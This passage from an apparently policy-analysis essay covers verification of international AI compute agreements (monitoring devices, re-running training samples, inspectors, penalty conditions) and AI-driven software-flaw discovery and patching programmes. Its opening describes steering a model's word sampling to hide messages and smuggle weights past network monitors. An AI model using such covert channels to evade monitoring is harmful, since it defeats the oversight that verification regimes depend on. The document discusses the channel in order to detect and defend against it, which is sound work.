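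Some ways of leaking information would remain. A language model chooses each word partly at random, and an owner could steer those choices to carry a hidden message of about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Encoding messages in fake hardware failures would leak only about a thousand bits a day, so the same model would take millions of years. If the computation is made exactly repeatable, inspectors can detect any steered word by running it again. The Chinese company DeepSeek published software for this in April 2026.

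The device does nothing about a secret computation whose results stay inside the building. It also fails if the owner has another way to send data out, so somebody must watch the site itself.

### Re-running samples of declared training

Matching hashes show that an owner has handed over the true records, but not that the records describe what the chips did. To check this, inspectors can repeat part of the work. During training, a developer would save copies of the model at intervals, record the data used between them and commit to hashes of everything. The inspectors would then choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from the earlier copy and see whether they got the later one.

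Checking a training run by repeating part of it need not take much computing power. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would cap ordinary training runs at 10²⁴ operations. Repeating 1 per cent of the largest permitted run would take 10²² operations, which 16 H100 chips could do in about a week.

Finding a place to repeat the training is difficult because whoever does it needs the developer's code, data and weights. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both governments would build and guard together, and from which neither could read data. No such centre exists, and they list a plan for one among the most valuable subjects for further research.

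Two groups are testing parts of the system. Amodo is working on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, combining network monitoring with a method for checking a model's output even when the hardware doesn't reproduce it exactly. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted equipment to racks of H100 servers and lets a government-funded team attack it. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is a good arrangement because a company that tests its own product has an incentive to stop early.

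Sampling covers only the computing that an owner declares. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a state might develop a forbidden training method on a small secret cluster and then use it for a large run on monitored chips. Inspectors who reviewed the large run could notice the new method, but they would have nothing to review if the state also did that run in secret.

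### Inspectors and insiders

Human inspection is the most familiar method. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and only three include re-running declared work. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations. Krawec (2026) goes through the agency's tools one by one in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* to see what AI inspectors could learn from them.

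Employees can also help verify compliance. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes legal protection for whistleblowers among its mechanisms. Harack and colleagues say governments could set up interviews and similar measures fairly quickly, but would not rely on them alone, because people can be unreliable and access to them creates security risks.

Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments do not have to wait for new technology and could instead give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This argument is strong as long as only a few known companies can train the most dangerous models, since a project of that size is hard to hide from auditors who can talk to the staff. It becomes weaker as the cost of training falls. It also assumes that each government would let the other's auditors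 into its most valuable companies, which privacy-preserving devices are meant to make unnecessary.

| Method | Readiness | Time or cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and sites | Works now for large sites | Rises as clusters shrink | Clusters below about 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Existing chip features | On some leading chips | Little new hardware | Both sides must trust the chip maker |
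| New chip features | Proposals | Several years | The same, and older chips lack them |
| Network monitoring | A design | A small team for a few months, for a demonstration | Messages hidden in model output |
| Re-running samples | Early pilots | The share of work repeated, plus a neutral data centre | Undeclared clusters |
| Inspectors and insiders | Familiar from nuclear treaties | Quick to begin | Human error and exposed secrets |

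*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists up to a hundred separate measures, and governments would use several at once. Two methods that each have a 50 per cent chance of catching a breach have a 75 per cent chance together if they fail for unrelated reasons. If both miss the same hidden cluster, the second adds nothing. Harack and colleagues would therefore like to run chip-based and network-based checks side by side.

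### Who might build the tools

In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide work full time on AI verification, and that total spending on the technical research has been under £15 million. He runs Amodo and says openly that he is promoting its business, so his figures deserve some caution. If they are even roughly right, the whole field has cost about as much as 650 H100 chips did in 2025.

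At that price any of the obvious candidates could pay alone, but each has a reason to wait.

- The US government has the most to offer. According to Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, its main AI testing agency has a budget of only $15 million a year. A working tool would also strengthen the case for a treaty that the White House doesn't want.
- China has wide powers over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin say that it splits AI oversight among several bodies and has no central testing agency. It may also expect the Americans to build something first.
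- Britain's AISI has nearly $90 million a year, close links with the country's cybersecurity agency and access to American models. But British developers released one notable model in 2025 against 59 from the United States, so most of what a treaty would restrain lies elsewhere.
- Frontier developers have the chips and the engineers. A company that built a good checking system would pay for it alone, and regulators might apply it to that company first.
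- Small firms such as Amodo and Lucid are willing, but their main customers will exist only if governments sign an agreement.

tomsmilton calls this a first-mover problem combined with a bystander effect, in which everyone assumes that somebody else will act. It resembles the second best-shot equilibrium in the three-developer example, where the middle developer works and the top one rests. Britain could easily end up as the middle developer here. A £10 million project would put it in front, in tomsmilton's estimate, and the two great powers could then leave the work to it.

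Governments hesitate to pay for verification tools when they have no agreement to use them on, and they hesitate to negotiate an agreement that they can't check. This circular problem, rather than cost, probably holds back the candidate methods. One supplier could solve it cheaply by developing the tools, which is the best reason to treat invention as a best-shot problem and to pay for it before any treaty exists.

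### One design or two

The best-shot rule assumes that everybody can use the best version, whoever made it. In the extreme case, the United States trusts only American tools and China trusts only Chinese ones. If the American tool catches 90 per cent of breaches and the Chinese tool catches 50 per cent, the Chinese government has only an even chance of detecting an American breach. It may then refuse to sign, however good the American tool is. The agreement therefore depends on the weaker tool, and each government needs a capable builder that it trusts.

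A design that both governments can examine avoids this. Cankaya and colleagues tried to design such a device because a survey by Ilhan and colleagues found that no single way of checking a chip's manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two governments could make monitoring equipment together in an older chip factory, since the equipment doesn't need the most advanced chips. Chinese, American and European researchers have begun discussing this kind of cooperation in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which considers how the two countries could do research that both would trust.

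The Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested methods for monitoring nuclear explosions, set a precedent for cooperation on verification. Britain also ran mock inspections at its own sensitive weapons sites around 1990 to learn whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. tomsmilton suggests running similar mock inspections at British data centres. Even if one shared design is enough, it would be sensible to fund two independent teams, because each would look for faults in the other's work and the cost is small.

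### From invention to installation

A design protects nobody until data centres install it. Let q₁ to qₘ be the quality of the available designs, measured as the chance that each would catch a breach at a site that uses it fully. Let z₁ to zₙ be the share of the computing that it covers at each site able to break the agreement. The chance of catching a cheat is then roughly

d = max(q₁, …, qₘ) × min(z₁, …, zₙ).

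Inventing verification methods follows the best-shot rule, while installing them follows the weakest-link rule. The formula uses a minimum because a cheater would choose the least covered site. Its first part also assumes that both governments accept the best design.

Suppose the best design catches 50% of breaches and the least covered site has equipment on 20% of its computing, so d is 0.10. Improving the design to catch 90% of breaches raises d to 0.18, while extending equipment to 90% of that site's computing raises it to 0.45, so in this case improving coverage helps more than improving the detection rate.

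Methods that depend on installed equipment can't detect a hidden cluster, so d is zero for all of them. Satellites, spies and whistleblowers are then the only protection. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that verification depends on finding hidden chips, but they don't think all research money should go to that problem, since progress on it may be harder.

The weakest-link formula is too strict in one respect, because a site with a few dozen old chips can't break the agreement today and shouldn't set the minimum. But Harack and colleagues' assumption about small sites suggests that more sites will count over time, and that each will need equipment, inspectors or both. One capable supplier can invent the verification method, but installing it requires the cooperation of every government with a large cluster on its territory.

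### The penalty that makes detection count

In the compute-cap example, two states each get 4 if both comply, and a state that breaks the cap alone gets 6. If inspectors catch it with probability d and it then pays a penalty s, it can expect

6 − ds.

Complying is the better choice when this is less than 4, so the condition is ds > 2. Better detection can make up for a lighter penalty, and a heavier penalty can make up for weaker detection. The table applies the condition to different levels of design and installation.

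| Best design | Least covered site | Detection, d | Penalty needed, s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | More than 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | More than 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | More than 4.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | More than 2.5 |

The agreement gives each state 4 instead of 2, so a penalty of 20 is ten times what a state gains from it. Governments therefore can't simply make up for poor detection with harsher threats. False alarms make this worse. If inspectors wrongly accuse a complying state with probability f, it can expect 4 − fs, and the condition becomes (d − f)s > 2. Complying also has to be better than the 2 that each state gets when both race, which requires fs < 2. A penalty can satisfy both conditions only if d is more than twice f. With a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, no penalty could sustain an agreement under the system in the second row of the table.

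Detection also has to come in time, so d in the formula is the chance of catching a breach while a penalty can still hurt the violator. If a forbidden training run takes 90 days and inspectors re-run samples once a year, they will often find the breach after the violator has its model.

### Who would impose the penalty

Koopmanschap and Barten stop at the moment of detection and leave the response to others. It is the least developed part of the subject.

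The other state is the simplest punisher. If it catches a breach and resumes its own training, the breaker's payoff falls from 6 to 2, a penalty of 4, so complying is the better choice when d is above a half. The threat is believable because that state does better by carrying it out, getting 2 instead of 0. But the punishment ends the agreement, and it comes too late against a rival that already has a decisive lead.

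A heavier penalty needs a state willing to accept the harm to itself from imposing it. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could each block a finding by the Executive Council, so neither could expect an official penalty for its own breach. They could act together against smaller states. The countries that control the chip supply could refuse to sell to a state that broke the agreement, though this would have little effect in the short run if that state had a large stock of chips. If both great powers broke the agreement, probably nobody could punish either, and each would go on racing because the other was.

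Governments could also build the penalty into the hardware. Under some proposals, chips would stop working unless their owner regularly passed an inspection to renew a licence. No council would have to vote to impose the penalty, and a state that expelled the inspectors would lose its computing power when the licences ran out. A rival could misuse licensing, as it could the mutual off-switches that Scher and colleagues considered, and Harack and colleagues list where to locate a licensing system among the political choices negotiators would face.

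Each government would have to punish its own companies. Lee and Hedlin note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The US government would therefore struggle to share this information even if it wanted to. In September 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was still not working two months later, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said the two sides would also discuss sharing ways to test advanced systems, which would at least give their engineers a reason to work together.

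## Finding and fixing software flaws with AI

Repairing software that everybody uses reduces the danger from AI models that can hack, because they have fewer flaws to find. Unlike caps, pauses and inspections, it works without rivals' agreement.

Repairing software flaws also reduces the structural risk that arises when AI changes governments' incentives. In 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that many analysts feared AI would help attackers in cyberspace more than defenders. A government that expects attackers to have the advantage has a reason to break into its rivals' networks before they break into its own, and to escalate quickly in a crisis. Even a government with purely defensive aims would feel this pressure, and fixing flaws before attackers can use them would ease it.

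### Who got the models

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, giving selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that it said could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and about 50 organisations had access at first. In June Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so defenders had a limited head start.

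OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, was broader and had approved 2,000 organisations by September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Its ordinary tier, Daybreak Blue, covers common defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives fewer organisations access to specialised models. Security firms and consultancies such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and Accenture also use the models on behalf of customers, who get no direct access (OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026)).

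Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement in August. Its business customers could have Claude Mythos 5, the successor model, scan their code and suggest repairs, but could not give it other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that sharing a suggested repair is much less risky than sharing the model itself. A company can therefore help more defenders without adding as many people who might misuse the model.

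### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. Outsiders cannot check most of the partners' results. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without appearing in any public count.

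Progress is easier to follow in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported flaws to their maintainers, the people who look after the code. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the early ones.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
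|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |

Over those five months, the share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched rose from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number unpatched tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Anthropic sent more than six reports for every patch. At the same pace of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the reports they already have. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are false alarms. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports without an independent check, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for them that way.

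In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only cover flaws already patched, 75 of the 530 serious ones reported by then, so it leaves out the slowest repairs. In June, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. Anthropic does publish a hash of each finding that it has reported or plans to report, so anyone can check that the details match once Anthropic releases them.

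VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, a figure repeated in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). KIberblick traced the gap between this figure and Anthropic's 629 to a difference in definitions. VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, whereas Anthropic counted every reported flaw that a maintainer has since patched, even if the maintainer never replied. The higher figure is the better measure of repairs. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest of its own.

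VulnCheck also wrongly treats about 1,650 entries marked as duplicates as flaws that other people found first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck reports that attackers are known to have used only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Perhaps most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or defenders fixed them in time.

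Maintainers also judge the reports more harshly than the companies do. Outside security firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 17 per cent of the total. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. They decided that 19 were not security flaws and the other six were minor. An analysis that VulnCheck cites found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of its findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

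OpenAI's open-source work is smaller than Anthropic's and puts more effort into repair. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 41 projects, 858 possible flaws, 263 patches written and 143 accepted by maintainers. That is 3.5 accepted patches per project, compared with 0.9 released patches per project for Anthropic. In Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits, researchers check each finding and test a patch before the maintainer sees it. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI worked with projects that had agreed to take part, and a maintainer can accept a patch before releasing it. Still, one would expect this difference if maintainers lack time more than information.

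Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that people marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed in more than 30,000 codebases between March and June. Neither company says how serious these flaws were.

### One finder and many installers

For shared code, discovery comes close to the best-shot rule, since once one company finds and reports a flaw, a second company that finds it later adds nothing. The rule fits only loosely, because different models may notice different flaws, and Anthropic says that public models can already find many flaws. Anyone can scan the code of an open-source project, but only the owner and people the owner allows can scan the code of a private product, so access mattered most to companies with large products of their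 own.

After a flaw is discovered, many more people have to act, as they do when verification equipment is installed. A maintainer has to write a patch, include it in the versions people use and release it, and then every user has to install it. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses projects that have fixed a flaw in their newest code but not in a released version. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases the fix, and warns that users may not have installed it widely. Its totals therefore leave out installation, which determines whether anyone is protected.

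Patching nearly all the computers on a network can leave it almost as exposed as before. Suppose a hospital has 500 computers on one network, and an intruder needs only one unpatched computer to get in. If each computer has a separate 99 per cent chance of being patched, the chance that all of them are is 0.7 per cent. If each has a 99.9 per cent chance, it is 61 per cent.

The hospital can also protect itself with the safer default settings, multi-factor login and detailed logs that Anthropic recommends, which help even when a patch arrives late. They work like the islander's dike around her own plot in Brooks's objection to Hirshleifer. Installing patches is therefore better described as a weaker-link good than a weakest-link one.

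Disclosure deadlines make slow repair more dangerous. Anthropic follows the software industry's convention, under which the finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. This gives users time to update, but maintainers who receive more reports than they can handle may see some flaws published before they have fixed them. Several maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

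### What the finders gained

Anthropic and OpenAI both paid to find software flaws in the same year, even though the best-shot rule gives each a reason to wait for others to do it. They probably did so mainly because each got something for itself.

Much of Anthropic's infrastructure runs on the open-source code it scanned. Anthropic also charges business customers its usual rates for scans by Mythos 5. Repairs help it sell Mythos-class models more widely, since a general release does less damage if defenders have already fixed the worst flaws.

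OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access for defenders with small budgets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products. The commitment will therefore cost OpenAI less than $1 billion. The company wants customers to use the credit within six months, and some of the water companies and local governments that use it may stay on as paying customers. OpenAI also offers every verified US government body Daybreak Blue at half price and Daybreak Red at the standard price.

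The flaws are real and the help is useful, but the companies supply most readily what they can also sell, which is model time. The same pattern appears in repair work. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have put $5 billion and 20,000 engineers into Lightwell, a project that had repaired more than 400 flaws in Java libraries since June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. Its premium service adapts repairs to the older versions that customers still run. The early adopters include Goldman Sachs, Visa and Citi, but a village water company probably can't afford this kind of help.

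### When an attacker gives up

Varian's paper ends with a short model of a defender and an attacker. The defender makes effort x at a cost of c per unit and gets v if the system works. The attacker makes effort y at a cost of d per unit and gets w if it fails. The chance that the system works depends on the difference between their efforts, x − y.

Varian finds that the outcome depends on which side has the lower cost-benefit ratio, which is c/v for the defender and d/w for the attacker. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to keep it away. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make its maximum effort, and the attacker makes enough effort to keep the defender at that maximum.

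AI changes both ratios, but not equally. In this invented example, v is 10, w is 5, and a unit of effort initially costs each side 1. Finding flaws accounts for 0.2 of the defender's cost, and repairing them and installing the fixes accounts for 0.8. The attacker has nothing to repair, so finding flaws accounts for 0.9 of his cost.

| Situation | c | c/v | d | d/w | Varian's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
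| Before AI | 1.00 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0.200 | Attacker gives up |
| AI makes finding ten times cheaper for both | 0.82 | 0.082 | 0.19 | 0.038 | Defender spends its maximum |
| Finding also becomes free for the defender | 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.19 | 0.038 | Defender spends its maximum |
| Finding is ten times cheaper for both, and repair and installation cost 80 per cent less | 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.19 | 0.038 | Attacker gives up |

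The same discovery tool helps the attacker more than the defender because finding flaws is most of the attacker's work. In this example, better discovery alone can't restore the defender's advantage because it can't lower the defender's cost below 0.80.

Varian gives only a sketch, and his dividing line is too sharp. Defence has diminishing returns, as effort does in his main model, so each extra unit of attack does more damage than the one before. An attacker will therefore either do nothing or attack as hard as he can. If P(x) = 1 − e^(−x) and the attacker can make at most 1 unit of effort, he does nothing only if his ratio is at least 1.72 times the defender's. This is true in the first and last rows. In the two middle rows the attacker uses his full effort, and the defender has to add a unit of effort to offset it, or use its maximum if it reaches that first.

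Varian's model has only one defender. If an attacker can enter a connected system through its least protected member, the ratio that matters is that of the member with the highest protection cost relative to its potential loss. A volunteer who earns nothing from his software loses little money when it fails, so his ratio can be very high even if millions of people depend on the code.

### Maintainers, small organisations and poorer states

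Many important software projects depend on very few people. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that, in 94 per cent of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 per cent of the code added in a year. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a report in which 11 of 23 critical projects had only one or two maintainers. One university teacher maintains, without pay, the main time-zone file for Linux-based systems. The original maintainer of libxml2, which many operating systems use to read data, stepped down in 2025 after years of work for little income.

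For these projects, helping to fix flaws probably does more good than finding more of them. Maintainers already have nearly 4,500 unpatched reports from Anthropic alone. In early June Anthropic expected rivals to have comparable models within a year, and open-weight models tend to follow the leaders by some months. If maintainers keep patching at their May-to-November pace, they will have fixed only about 690 more of these flaws by June 2027. More reports would lengthen the queue, and false ones would take time that maintainers need for patching. On 26 October curl stopped taking private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because it was receiving so many reports of all kinds.

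KIberblick runs its own search for flaws, in which someone checks every finding before a maintainer sees it. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. This fix rate is self-reported and comes from a very small search, but it again suggests that checking matters more than the number of findings.

More discovery still makes sense for companies with engineers who can repair what the models find, as Mozilla's did. It also makes sense for code that nobody has checked yet, because maintainers can't patch flaws that nobody has found. Anthropic could scan neglected but widely used projects and send maintainers only the worst flaws, each with a tested patch.

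The form of the aid matters too, because credits for AI models can help to write a patch but can't pay a maintainer to review it. In March seven companies and divisions, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million to help maintainers sort and repair reported flaws, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Anthropic had given $4 million in direct donations by August, when it announced a further $35 million in credits for its models. In cash, that $35 million would come to about $51,000 for each of the 680 projects that have received Anthropic's reports, enough to pay for months of a maintainer's time in many countries.

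Money would not remove every delay. Phil Estes, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, told Higgins in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs* that working with existing projects is the tricky step, because open source has always depended on trust. An unfamiliar engineer who submits a patch has to earn that trust, and maintainers have good reason to be cautious about changes to code that millions of people run.

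Small organisations have a different problem, since they mostly install software that others write. OpenAI's $1 billion is for water and power companies, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Access to a model is of little use to a water company with no security staff. OpenAI has started a pilot to provide training and hands-on help with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, an American body that supports thousands of public organisations.

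Poorer states are having to wait longer for this help. The government partners OpenAI named in June were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, along with European Union institutions. Its $1 billion programme started in the United States and was to reach partner countries later. Anthropic said it intended to extend Glasswing much further geographically, but its first two groups were mostly organisations whose failure could affect very large numbers of people. That is a sensible way to choose whose code to scan first, but it leaves out many of the places that will be slowest to install the repairs.

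Slow patching in poorer countries matters more to richer countries when their systems are closely connected. An unpatched hospital in a poor country mainly endangers its own patients, but a flaw in a shared supplier or payment network can spread damage to other countries. Subsidised scanning would do little for the hospital, which needs a free patch for the old software version it runs and a technician to install it.
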